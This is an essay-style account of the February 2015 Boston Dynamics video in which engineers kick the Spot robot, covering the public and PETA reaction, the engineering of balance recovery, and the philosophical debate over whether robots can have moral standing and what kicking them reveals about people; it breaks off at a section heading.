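# The February 2015 video of Boston Dynamics engineers kicking the Spot robot

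## The February 2015 video, the public reaction and PETA's statement

On 9 February 2015, the American robotics company Boston Dynamics published "Introducing Spot", a two-minute YouTube video presenting a four-legged walking robot about the size of a large dog. In the first half minute, employees kick the robot in the side, once in an office and once, harder, outdoors. It staggers both times but stays on its feet. Millions of people watched the video within days. Many wrote that they felt sorry for the robot, others mocked them, and journalists asked whether kicking a robot could be cruel. The animal rights group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) gave a short statement, which at least one outlet reported as an attack on the video.

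Philosophers and psychologists have used the case ever since, because many of the people quoted at the time were bothered by the kick even though few claimed that the robot could feel it. They have asked whether a robot can have moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and that someone could therefore wrong it. They have also asked what kicking a robot reveals about the person who does it, whether or not the robot has moral standing.

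### The company and the robot

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had run the Leg Lab, a laboratory for legged machines. He recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert* that the idea went back to a conference he attended as a graduate student. A speaker there showed a six-legged robot that always kept at least three of its feet on the ground, which made it as stable as a table but slow. Raibert thought animals didn't move that way, since they bounce and have to predict where their bodies are about to be. He built a one-legged hopping machine instead and took its skeleton in a suitcase to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which sent him $250,000.

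The military also funded BigDog, the gasoline-powered robot pack animal that made the company well known in the 2000s. Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013 for an undisclosed sum, as Altatis noted in the Australian edition of the International Business Times.

Spot weighed 160 pounds (73 kg), against 240 for BigDog. A battery drove an electric motor, the motor drove a pump, and hydraulic pressure moved the legs. A spinning sensor on the head helped the robot find its way. The public got little more than that. Ackerman, in *Spot Is Boston Dynamics' Nimble New Quadruped Robot*, grumbled admiringly that the company had put out a video with a four-sentence description and nothing else, no press release and no interviews. (The robot that Boston Dynamics now sells under the name Spot is a later and much lighter machine of 55 pounds, with no hydraulics. Boston Dynamics' *Introducing Spot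 (previously SpotMini)* (2016) refers to the robot of the 2015 video as "Spot Classic".)

### Why engineers push legged robots

A trotting four-legged robot stands on two diagonally opposite feet at a time, with no support on either side of the line between them. A kick to the side pushes the body sideways. The planted feet can do little to stop that motion, so the robot has to cancel it with its next step, which works only if the foot lands in the right place. Raibert lists foot placement as one of three things his hopping machines had to control. The other two were the energy of the bounce and the angle of the body, which the machine corrected by twisting at the hip while its foot was on the ground.

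Roboticists call the right place the capture point. The simplest model treats the body as a single mass that stays at a constant height h above the ground and balances on a weightless leg. When the body is a horizontal distance x from the foot, gravity accelerates it away from the foot at (g/h) × x, where g is 9.81 m/s². A body that is moving towards the spot above the foot therefore slows down as it comes, and it stops exactly above the foot if its speed v satisfies v² = (g/h) × x². Solving for x gives the distance at which the foot should land:

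distance = v × √(h/g)

If the foot is any closer, the body passes over it and keeps falling, while a foot placed further out makes the body stop short and fall back the way it came.

This example uses assumed values for the kick and the robot's height. A force of 400 newtons applied for a tenth of a second delivers an impulse of 40 newton-seconds, which would give the 73 kg robot a sideways speed of about 0.55 m/s. If its center of mass is at a height h of 0.6 m, √(h/g) is about 0.25 seconds, and the foot must land about 14 cm out to the side.

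That answer assumes the foot lands at once. Real legs take time to swing, and meanwhile the body topples faster and faster. In the same model, a delay of t seconds multiplies the distance from the old foothold by e raised to the power t × √(g/h), so a delay of only 0.2 seconds turns 14 cm into about 30. This is why the robot scrambles after each kick in the video. It has to take a quick, wide sidestep, much as a dog or a person would if shoved from the side. The movement looked to many viewers like an animal in trouble, though it showed engineers that the controller was working.

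Raibert says the company put the test in its publicity because people can't see balance until something threatens it. He learned from his early hopping machines that film of a robot merely hopping didn't impress people. Film that included a few falls showed them how easily the robot could fall, which helped them see that it was balancing the rest of the time. For years he made the final cut of most of the company's videos himself, and he preferred to show something worth seeing without titles or explanation. *How Boston Dynamics' Robot Videos Became Internet Gold* (Simon, 2018) reports that the company discovered its audience when somebody posted a video from its website on YouTube without asking. The video had 3.5 million views within weeks.

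Videos of Boston Dynamics robots being kicked were familiar by 2015. C-Lab's *Robotic 'pack mule' displays stunning reflexes* (2006) described new footage of BigDog recovering from "a hefty kick". In *Our robot overlords* (2008), the astronomer and blogger Phil Plait wrote that another video of BigDog being kicked "freaks me the heck out". When Spot appeared, Robohub's *Introducing Spot, a new smaller 4-legged robot from Boston Dynamics* (2015) called its surviving a kick "the usual Boston Dynamics trick", and Anderson, at the technology site Motherboard, called kicking the robot a signature move. He guessed that it was either an easy stress test or a way of showing off, perhaps both. The company did not answer his request for comment.

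### The two minutes of film

The video opens with Spot walking down a corridor in the company's offices. A man steps out and kicks it, and its legs scrabble sideways until it is steady again. The harder kick comes outdoors, 26 seconds in. Peralta (2015), in *A Robot That Just Won't Quit Even When It's Kicked*, told readers of NPR's news blog to pay close attention at that point. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* described the employees as "gleefully smiling" while the robot regained its balance.

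Most of the remaining minute and a half shows no kicking. Spot climbs stairs and rocky slopes, jogs beside a person, and outpaces BigDog as the two go uphill. At 1:20, in the scene that looks most like companionship, one Spot bumps repeatedly into a second until the two line up and climb a hill side by side. Engelking's *This New Four-Legged Robot Is Basically Invincible* includes a comment from the Princeton biologist Iain Couzin, who thought the collisions themselves could produce the alignment because each robot pushes against the other, much as simple collisions can produce collective motion in animal groups.

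The video ends with text stating that no robots were harmed in its making. The line is modeled on the notice about animals at the end of feature films. It is presumably a joke, but it suggests that somebody at the company had foreseen how the kicks would look.

Live Science's *Meet Spot* reported that the video had close to 1 million views on 10 February, one day after its release. Engelking reported almost 3 million after two days, and Altatis reported more than 3 million a little later.

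### Pity, jokes and scorn

Some viewers quickly felt sorry for the robot. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) reproduces a tweet from 10 February asking Boston Dynamics to stop kicking "those poor robots", and one from the next day whose writer thought robots were cool but "actually felt sorry for this one when it was kicked", because it looked so much like a dog. Woollaston (2015) collected more reactions for MailOnline, including a tweet that said "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog seems wrong." A MailOnline reader threatened to kick the man in the video. CNNMoney reported that one Reddit user knew the robot was not sentient, meaning that it could not have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, but still expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking it.

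Some journalists also noticed themselves reacting to Spot as if it had feelings. The Journal's headline, *Watching Google's new robot dog get kicked is oddly unsettling*, is a fair summary of the mood, although the article observed that Spot moves more like a horse than a dog. The Independent's *Robot dog* described a moment when the robot "seems to cower" and said that the whirr of its motors sounded a little like whimpering. The same article attributed the apparent cowering to projection and to the mechanism that keeps the robot upright. Researchers would call this projection anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or motives to something that is not human. The Independent also asked what people should think about sending such robots to war if a kick excites sympathy.

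A second kind of response was to joke about robots taking revenge. The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics shows off new robot dog* (2015) appeared the day the video came out, and the rest of its headline said that the company "dooms us all by kicking it". The article said that future robots would be able to search YouTube and might go after only the man in the video. The Journal hoped that later robots would not hold the kick against us. Like the pity, the joke assumes a robot that minds being kicked, but people can make the joke without committing themselves to that belief.

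Other people were scornful, mostly of those who pitied the robot. One Twitter user wrote that a dog "feels, breathes, and remembers", whereas a robot is a piece of sheet metal. Another asked whether it was cruel to kick a hammer, a rock or a cardboard box. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told CNN that the kick would be unethical only if the robot could feel pain (quoted in Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?*, 2015).

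Sources disagree about how angry viewers were. Küster and colleagues write that viewers "were outraged" and call the outcry wide-ranging and pervasive. The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack*, published during the outcry, described "yowls of not-so-serious outrage". The Register's description fits the surviving comments better. Most express brief discomfort or are jokes, and several combine the discomfort with admiration for the engineering. But these comments don't show how common each reaction was, because press articles in February 2015 quoted only a handful each, chosen for being quotable, and researchers began counting reactions only years later.

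Boston Dynamics and Google did nothing to steer the public reaction. CNNMoney asked Google what Spot was for and whether kicking it was "inhumane", and got no immediate reply. Leaving viewers to interpret a video themselves works well when they all see the same thing in it, but here engineers saw a test of balance and many other people saw a man kicking a dog.

### PETA's statement

PETA's comment is the most repeated part of the episode, and often the most distorted. In a two-sentence statement printed by CNNMoney, PETA said that it "deals with actual animal abuse every day" and so "won't lose sleep over this incident". It acknowledged that "it's far better to kick a four-legged robot than a real dog", but added that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate", citing the viewers' comments as evidence.

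In the first sentence, PETA declines to treat the robot as a victim. The second describes people's distaste for a certain kind of act. PETA did not ask Boston Dynamics to stop or claim that the video would lead anyone to hurt an animal. Altatis nevertheless reported that PETA "slammed the video for apparently encouraging animal abuse", quoted the mild statement a paragraph later as support, and added that the company had yet to respond to the accusation, although the statement contains no such accusation.

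Contemporary coverage suggests that PETA commented because it was asked. Woollaston introduces its statement with "When questioned about the video". An early version of the CNN story, which survives on a local television station's site as CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick its robot puppy*, has "PETA hasn't yet weighed in" where the later version has the statement. CNN's journalists therefore had PETA in mind before it had said anything, as did a MailOnline reader who commented "Where's PETA". Küster and colleagues write that the outcry was so large that PETA "found it necessary to get involved", which suggests instead that it volunteered its opinion.

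This is not proof, because Woollaston's article drew on CNN's coverage and she may have inferred from PETA's statement that a reporter had asked for comment. Most likely, though, viewers joked about calling PETA, a reporter did call, and PETA replied with a couple of dry sentences that let it mention real dogs.

PETA's later conduct fits that reading. In March 2026 it wrote to President Trump asking him to replace US military and police dogs with robots, and named Spot as a candidate. PETA (2026) favoured robots because they "obviously won't suffer or die" if someone shoots, stabs, punches or kicks them.

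### What the company did next

Boston Dynamics kept pushing its robots on camera. On 23 February 2016 it released a video in which a man shoves Atlas, its two-legged humanoid, with a hockey stick. The next day, Darrow (2016) collected tweets about it for Fortune in *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’*. They resembled the reactions to the Spot video, with "Stop hitting that poor thing!" alongside greetings for the new robot overlord. Some later sources misdate the Atlas video. Küster and colleagues place it in 2015 with the Spot kick, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018) places it in February 2017. Darrow's article, written the day after the release, confirms the 2016 date.

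This time the sympathy turned into organised satire. Digital Trends' *The latest Boston Dynamics video has inspired tons of 'Robot Lives Matter' parody videos* describes a spoof charity appeal that a YouTube user named Greg Killian made from footage of Spot and other robots being kicked, pushed and tricked. The appeal was presented as coming from the "ASPCA", here the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Androids, and it soon had 680,000 views. Killian sold T-shirts and promised a tenth of the proceeds to the real ASPCA, an animal charity. A separate "Stop Robot Abuse" site sold shirts printed with a still of the 2015 kick. The T-shirts used "robot abuse" as a joke, but in robotics research the term means treating a robot in ways that would be abusive towards a person or an animal, without implying that the robot is harmed.

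In February 2018, Boston Dynamics released "Testing Robustness", in which a smaller robot, then called SpotMini, tries to open an office door. A man with a hockey stick knocks its arm away from the handle, pushes the door shut and finally, as HEXUS recounts, drags the robot backwards by its tail. The robot eventually gets through. Futurism's *Boston Dynamics’s SpotMini Is Really, Really Determined to Open Doors* quotes a disclaimer from the video's YouTube description: "This testing does not irritate or harm the robot." The company also explained there that the ability to cope with disturbances makes the robot work better. It was now answering the complaint plainly and in advance, whereas its on-screen disclaimer in 2015 had been a film-credit joke that did not explain the kick.

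At the Web Summit conference in Lisbon in 2019, Raibert said that he no longer knocked robots over just to show people that they could get up again, according to BBC News' *Boston Dynamics boss learned by unbalancing toddler*. He said he had done so because he felt like a "proud parent". He had once pushed his one-year-old daughter over while she was learning to balance, to see what would happen. He had it on video, and got "some grief" for that as well.

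He continued to support disturbing robots as a way to test them. In the later podcast interview, he cites the videos of engineers shoving the door and pulling on a rope as examples of diligence, by which he means refusing to be satisfied with a robot that fails at the first surprise. He also didn't accept that the public disliked what it saw. He told the BBC that the company's YouTube videos always got more than 95% thumbs-up "from our followers", and he wondered whether the press had any real information behind words like "creepy" and "terrifying". The question was reasonable, but a thumbs-up from a follower is also weak evidence, because people who follow a robotics company already like robots and can approve of the engineering while still wincing at the kick.

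## Whether a robot that feels nothing can be wronged: the argument since 2015

Noel Sharkey told CNN in February 2015 that kicking Spot would be unethical only if the robot could feel pain. Hot Air also reports that he admired the engineering, because robots usually fall over when kicked, and that he attributed the pity to anthropomorphism, which designers exploit even in the shapes of cars. He worried that people who are cruel to lifelike things may become crueller to living ones, but that is a separate argument about the person doing the kicking.

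His answer compresses a short argument about the robot:

1. Only beings that can feel pain have moral standing.
2. Spot cannot feel pain.
3. So Spot has no moral standing, and nobody wrongs it by kicking it.

Others make Sharkey's argument with sentience, consciousness or rationality in place of pain: only things with property P have moral standing, this robot lacks P, so it has none. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, 2025) rejects this way of reasoning, but presents P as a sufficient condition for standing. If P is only sufficient, a robot that lacks it might still have standing for some other reason. *Is it time for robot rights?* (Müller, 2021), which defends the orthodox view, starts from a necessary condition, so a robot that fails to meet it has no standing. Sharkey's argument needs Müller's version, which is harder to defend because it implies that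 nothing else could give standing to a robot that feels no pain.

People were arguing this way long before the video. In 2004, The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* discussed Aibo, Sony's robot pet. When its owner hit it on the nose, Aibo appeared hurt and learned not to repeat what it had been doing. Researchers at the University of Washington felt obliged to explain that, contrary to Sony's claim, Aibo had no true emotions. PETA welcomed Aibo as a pet that people could forget about without consequence.

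Aibo at least imitated being hurt. Spot's stagger was only its balance control, and it would have needed much the same sidestep after slipping on ice. A kicked dog sidesteps for the same mechanical reason, so even in a dog the sidestep is poor evidence of pain. Yelping, favouring the sore side or keeping away from the man afterwards would be better evidence. This doesn't prove that Spot felt nothing, but it removes the only reason the video gives for thinking that it felt something. The philosophers who have taken up the case mostly dispute whether a robot must be able to feel to be wronged, or whether the question should be settled by this kind of argument at all, rather than whether Spot felt anything.

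### Robots as property, and a lower bar

Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, argues that robots are property, so people owe them nothing. She allows that robots might one day be moral patients, beings that others can wrong. Müller quotes her definition of a moral patient as something "a society deems itself responsible for preserving the wellbeing of", and she thinks societies already treat particular books and flags that way. On this definition, people could make robots moral patients by taking responsibility for their wellbeing, so her position is best read as advice not to build or adopt robots to which people would owe anything.

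The argument is weaker as an inference from ownership. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, points out that people own animals and the law still forbids cruelty to them. People also once owned other people. If a robot had moral standing, that would be a reason to reconsider who may own it, so Boston Dynamics' ownership of Spot can't show that Spot had none.

In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a machine could be a moral agent without any mental states if it was interactive, autonomous and adaptable enough. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) considers whether the same criteria could also make a machine a moral patient, something that can be wronged. Spot might well qualify, since it reacts to a kick and recovers without anyone steering its feet. But Coeckelbergh objects that most people don't think these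 abilities are enough, because a robot could have all of them and still feel nothing when someone abuses it. The abilities help a machine cope, but they give no reason to think that anything can go well or badly for the machine itself.

### Coeckelbergh's doubts

CNN quoted Mark Coeckelbergh in the same article as Sharkey, as he noted in a post on his website, *Quoted on CNN about “Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?”* (2015). His 2018 paper opens with Spot and the tweets pitying it. He calls this pity puzzling, given that robots are machines. He considers arguments from Kant and from virtue ethics, and thinks virtue ethics probably offers the strongest case against mistreating robots. But he is dissatisfied that both arguments concern only the human, so he turns to the argument from properties, and has two doubts about it.

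The first question is how anyone knows which properties matter for moral standing. People have been confidently wrong about this before, when they denied moral standing to slaves and animals. The second question is how anyone knows which entities have those properties. Scientists keep discovering new facts about fish and plants, and nobody can directly observe what an animal experiences.

Both doubts are more serious for fish than for Spot. Reformers often changed minds about animals by pointing to a property, the capacity to suffer, that others had ignored or denied. That history is as much a reason to examine properties more closely as to stop examining them. Engineers wrote Spot's controller, so they understand what it does in a way that nobody understands a fish. Their knowledge doesn't settle what consciousness is, and a complicated enough machine might have capacities that its makers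 never planned, but this is unlikely for a 2015 robot designed to put its feet in the right place.

Coeckelbergh's deeper objection is that the argument relies on "a kind of moral dissection", in which the philosopher strips an entity down to a few properties and judges it from a detached standpoint. People meet a robot in a particular situation, with a name and a story attached. He cites experiments in which the researcher Kate Darling asked people to smash small toy robots and found that they hesitated longer if she had introduced the robot with a personal name or a lifelike backstory. He also borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a banknote, which is money only because people collectively declare it to be. Perhaps "mere machine" is also a status that people have declared.

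Under his alternative, the relational approach, moral standing arises from how people relate to an entity rather than from fixed properties such as sentience. He concludes only that people should be less certain about what has moral standing, and more patient and cautious in deciding. He doesn't claim that the employees wronged Spot. Darling's experiments couldn't support that claim, since they show that a story changes how people treat a robot, and a story can do that whether or not it is true.

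David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, takes the approach further in his book *Robot Rights* (2018). According to Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*, the book ends by calling for a relational understanding of robots rather than an ontological one, which is based on what they are. Gunkel builds on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we encounter another being, and face the demand to respond to it, before we know what it is. In a paper with Küster and Swiderska that cites the book, Gunkel treats the Spot kick as a sign that the division of the world into "who" and "what" is becoming harder to maintain. The paper's other example is HitchBOT, a talking robot that had hitchhiked across Canada before vandals in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms in August 2015. Thousands of people expressed sympathy, and some apologised to the robot directly.

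It's reasonable to say the tweets express strain, but that doesn't mean the categories are wrong. Several of the people who pitied Spot said at the same time that it was only a robot. They kept the distinction, but it didn't stop them from feeling pity.

### If standing follows from how people respond

The relational approach has a problem when people's responses are misguided. Spot looked like a dog and millions of people watched it stumble, while most people feel little sympathy for a rat in a glue trap. If moral standing follows from how people respond, the robot could outrank the rat, although only the rat can suffer. Spot might also lose most of its standing if it were put on wheels, even though a kick would affect it no differently.

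Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticise industrial farming for turning animals into raw material, through language and technology that keep people from facing them, and they could criticise indifference to the rat in the same way. But then they need some way to tell a good relation from a bad one. The obvious reason to think people relate badly to the rat is that it suffers, and suffering is a property of the rat.

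Müller likes nice pencils and expects people to treat them with care. He argues that if feeling responsible for something gives it moral standing, then his pencils have moral standing, which he calls "pretty close to absurd". A society that worshipped pencils could ask outsiders to respect its customs, but outsiders needn't conclude that pencils can be wronged, any more than they would accept that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so. He concludes that the approach is a form of relativism, which leaves no room for moral progress or for being wrong about moral status. Kęstutis Mosakas, who defended the properties view in a 2021 chapter, also charges the approach with relativism.

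Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that their relativism doesn't make every standard acceptable, because a community has to establish its standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. Once the community has granted a status, that status is a social fact that no individual can undo alone. This answers the objection about the man who loves his pencils, but not the one about the pencil-worshipping society, where the status of pencils would be just as stable. Slavery was also a stable social fact, so stability doesn't show that a status is justified.

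Müller does account for the feeling that one shouldn't stamp on other people's pencils. Objects can have what he calls a derived moral status, so stepping on a person's teddy bear wrongs the person. This explains much of what is wrong with smashing somebody else's robot, but not why it would be wrong to kick Spot, since the employees in the video were testing their own company's machine.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), doubts that basing robots' standing on how humans relate to them avoids human chauvinism. He also argues that relationalism is really a version of the properties view, because how people relate to a thing depends on its properties. People certainly pitied Spot because it had four legs and scrabbled. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to abolish properties, and that what counts is how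 properties appear to us within a relation. They also reverse Sætra's argument, arguing that people first treat something as mattering and then find in it the properties that justify doing so. This describes a viewer who sees Spot cower well, but it fits less well with the Reddit user who expected to feel guilty about kicking Spot while knowing that it was not sentient. Later studies confirm that sympathy and attributions of consciousness do not always occur together.

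Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, considers how people's moral regard for a robot changes when they learn more about it. He uses an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen chatted and played with a humanoid robot, Robovie, for about fifteen minutes. An adult then ordered it into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Robovie is easy to feel for, but a person in another room was operating it. Köhler expects people who learn this to withdraw their moral regard, even if they still feel sympathy. A defender of the relational approach could reply that only well-informed responses count. Köhler argues that the defender would then have to say when people are right to see a mind in something, which is the question the approach was meant to avoid.

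Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object to the debate itself. In *Robot Rights?* (2020) they credit Gunkel with never inventing fantasies of sentient machines, but see no reason to treat social robots as special, since people can also fall in love with a car or an espresso machine. They are angrier that Coeckelbergh moves from the emancipation of slaves and women to that of robots, because they think listing people and robots together dehumanises the people. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh believe their approach does the opposite by exposing how powerful groups have decided who counts. That may be so, but slaves had always been human and their owners were wrong about them, and nobody has shown that people are making a comparable mistake about Spot.

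### Danaher's test of behaviour

Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that everyone agrees has moral standing, people should grant it the same standing. This view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, allows sentience to remain the basis of moral standing but treats outward behaviour as enough evidence of it. Pain may be what matters, but people learn of another's pain only from what they can observe. They believe that a dog feels pain because it yelps when hurt and recoils from the things that hurt it. If a robot did the same, they would have to treat it the same way or explain why the behaviour is evidence of pain only in the dog.

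"Consistently" is meant to rule out simple tricks. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. The next day you see the friend running and jumping in the street. You would conclude from this further behaviour, without inspecting anyone's inner states, that the friend had been faking. Spot does badly by this standard because it shows only one reaction to a kick, which can be explained as keeping its balance. Aibo was closer to passing in 2004 because it acted hurt and could learn. This is awkward for the test, since Sony had designed the toy to give that impression.

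Critics have focused on this weakness. Müller objects that good grounds for believing something don't make it true, and that a manufacturer may build a robot specifically to make people believe it has moral status. Smids, in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), argues that the theory is strongest as an inference to the best explanation, which allows facts about how a robot works to count as evidence. Pain is the best explanation of a dog's yelp, but if engineers have programmed a robot to play a yelp whenever a sensor registers a knock, the program explains the sound without any need to assume pain.

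Danaher answers this kind of objection by arguing that origins shouldn't matter, because evolution shaped humans, breeders design animals, and a genetically engineered child would have full moral standing. He is right that having a designer doesn't prevent a being from feeling, but it can make the being's behaviour weaker evidence of feeling if the designer set out to produce that behaviour.

Köhler also imagines a machine with every possible input and response of a human life stored on a chip. It would act exactly like the human, yet if a boulder were about to crush one of them, nobody would hesitate to save the human. Danaher can exclude this machine, because he counts the workings of the brain as observable behaviour and the chip doesn't work like a brain. Köhler replies that this requires Danaher to take a position on what a mind is.

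### Work from 2025 and 2026

The two sides have hardly changed their positions. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), which defends the properties view, objects that the relational approach makes moral standing depend on human recognition and leaves out artificial intelligence that has no social life. It lists rationality, autonomy and self-awareness among the relevant properties. Sharkey uses a different criterion and would disagree with the paper about a self-aware machine that felt nothing, though Spot meets neither standard. In his 2025 book *The Moral Circle*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo keeps sentience as the criterion but lowers the standard of proof to a high enough probability. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite him as a current example of the reasoning they oppose.

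*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) renews Birhane and van Dijk's complaint, arguing that attention to speculative future machines pushes aside documented harms that algorithms already do to people. This point is about priorities, so it could be correct even if some robots had moral standing.

The relational approach is now also applied to companion chatbots. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) proposes graduated moral consideration based on relationships and capabilities, and formal assessments of what those relationships do. It doesn't claim that any current system is conscious. Its cases include Replika, a companion app whose users grieved when the company changed its personality. These relationships are long and the harm is real, but it falls on the users, whose moral standing nobody doubts. Most viewers of the two-minute Spot video would never meet the robot, so there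 is much less of a relationship to assess.

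## What kicking a robot says about the person who kicks: the debate up to 2023

People who think Spot had no moral standing can still object to the kick by faulting the man who delivered it. Immanuel Kant argued this way about animals in the eighteenth century. He held that only rational beings have moral standing, so a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living does the dog no wrong. But the man "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", in the translation that Coeckelbergh quotes in *How to Use Virtue Ethics for Thinking About the Moral Standing* (2020). He has a duty to other people to exercise those qualities. Kant adds that someone who already displays such cruelty to animals is "no less hardened towards men".

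Kant objects that shooting the dog may make the man crueller, or may show that he is already cruel. Both objections recur in the debate about robots, and they need different evidence. Researchers could test whether kicking robots makes people crueller, but showing what a kick reveals about a person requires an account of the person's motives.

Three years before the Spot video, Darling wrote in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) that Kant's argument "logically extends" to robotic companions. She pointed to parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet, both to protect an expensive toy and to keep the child from doing the same to the cat. She thought that even well-informed adults might blur the difference between alive and lifelike, and that societies might one day want laws to protect robots, modelled on those against animal abuse.

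Her tentative definition of a social robot, a machine designed to interact socially with humans, would exclude Spot. She recognized this gap. The US military once tested a six-legged robot that, like Spot, was not designed to win sympathy. It cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he couldn't stand watching the robot drag itself along on its last leg, and he called the test inhumane.

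L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology, discussed the Spot clip in March 2015 in *On the Moral Implications of Willful Acts of Virtual Harm*, published on The Frailest Thing. He had read Noel Sharkey's answer on CNN and doubted that it was complete. He quotes the philosopher Charlie Huenemann on a player who chops up the Minecraft dog that has accompanied him on many adventures and reports feeling no attachment to it. "Well, you should have", Huenemann imagines people mumbling. Sacasas proposes asking both what sort of person a technology will make of its user and what sort of person its use reveals. He thereby separates two complaints that Kant ran together, though he doesn't answer either question about the man in the video.

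### Whether cruelty to robots becomes a habit

The cruel habits argument depends on an empirical premise. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), states it as the claim that people who regularly mistreat robots that look and behave as if they were sentient become more likely to treat humans badly. If that is true, and people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat humans badly, they have a moral reason not to mistreat such robots. Flattery defends the argument but knows of no study that shows the causal link.

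Kant accepted that the dog could suffer, whereas nothing suffers when somebody kicks Spot. The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that people believe an animal's cries come from pain but don't believe this of a robot, so a habit of smashing robots may not affect how they treat animals or humans. Flattery replies that moral reactions often depend little on such beliefs. He cites the Spot video, which upset many people although everyone knew the robot couldn't suffer. He fears that people who keep suppressing this reaction around robots will weaken it around humans as well. The video shows that people can have the reaction without believing the robot suffers, but not that suppressing it does any harm. Surgeons learn to suppress their reaction to cutting into people, and this doesn't seem to make them more violent outside work.

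Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, thinks the premise that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat each other is too disputed to rely on. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) places it within a long-running dispute over whether enjoying violent games or pornography changes how people treat each other. Many social psychologists consider it obvious that violent media make people more violent. Many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this, and stress that nobody has shown an effect on national crime rates. Sparrow therefore thinks that condemning robot kicking on these grounds will persuade only those who already agree. He doesn't reject the premise himself. He points out that advertisers spend a lot of money on the assumption that representations change behaviour, and that researchers who promise educational robots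 assume it too.

Later evidence hasn't settled the debate. Flattery cites a 2020 resolution by the American Psychological Association that links violent games to more aggression and less empathy, but other research finds no such link, and nobody has conclusively tied the games to real violence. A decisive experiment would have to give long-term players the means to assault real people and see whether they did, which no ethics board would approve. Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a better comparison, because robots, like animals, have bodies. People who abuse animals are more likely to abuse people, but a lack of empathy could explain both, in which case the cruelty to animals would be a symptom of bad character rather than a cause. The cruel habits argument is a reasonable worry about toddlers, but for now it is speculative when applied to adults.

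If the argument is sound, it is also a reason to build fewer lifelike robots, which its supporters may not want. Flattery points out that not building robots that seem to suffer would protect humans more effectively than building them and then giving them rights. His advice would have been hard to apply to Spot, because its lifelike stagger came from the steps it had to take to stay upright.

### Sparrow's case for real vice

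Sparrow avoids predictions by turning to virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express or form. In this tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, vices consist partly of what a person feels and fantasises about. Someone who takes pleasure in "torturing" a robot may therefore be cruel even if they never harm an animal.

Sparrow's paper opens with the Spot video and the many YouTube commenters who felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel. He concedes that not everybody agrees, and uses three imagined cases to show that people judge some treatment of robots morally. In the first, a man beats a much more realistic robot dog, which flinches, cowers and cries out. He grows increasingly enraged and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, another man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one but swears at the black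 one and sometimes beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects people to find this wrong even if you never hear about it.

These cases make it hard to deny that someone can act badly towards an unfeeling machine that he owns. They don't show that the engineers acted badly towards Spot, because each case adds something that the video lacks. The man with the bat is in a rage, the owner of the butlers is a racist, and the former partner is acting out an assault on a real person. Someone who calmly hit the realistic dog once to check that its cry worked would be testing the product.

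Sparrow has no matching intuition about kindness. He imagines an owner who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it gently, and he sees nothing admirable in this. He concludes that people can show real vice, but not real virtue, in how they treat robots.

He explains this partly by the precariousness of virtue. There are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be sick than healthy, and a community loses more by overlooking a vice than a virtue. So people are rightly more suspicious of apparent virtue. A bungled murder attempt is still nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes observers doubt that the person really wanted to help. Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot is likewise still cruelty even though it can't succeed, while kindness to a robot deserves less credit because it can't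 benefit anyone.

The comparison with murder is the weakest step in the paper. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill somebody, so a man who shoots a shop-window dummy, knowing what it is, hasn't attempted murder. The man who kicked Spot also knew what it was. Sparrow's earlier point about pleasure is stronger, because the man shooting the dummy may still enjoy the thought of shooting a person.

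Sparrow admits that precariousness only reduces the credit due to kindness. To remove that credit altogether, he appeals to practical wisdom, which Aristotle thought every virtue required. Practical wisdom combines an understanding of what makes a human life good with enough knowledge of the world to act on that understanding. Kindness aims to improve a creature's life. A wise person knows that patting a robot can't do that, so the patting isn't kindness. Cruelty needs no wisdom, so it can be real even when misdirected.

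Sparrow makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog. He also allows that a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be responding to what the robot represents. The wince may then come from concern for dogs, which would be evidence of a kind disposition. This seems fair to the viewers of 2015. One viewer tweeted that kicking a dog, "even a robot dog", seems wrong, and was apparently thinking about dogs. Sparrow would presumably give less credit to the viewer who asked Boston Dynamics to stop kicking "those poor robots".

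### Coeckelbergh's reply

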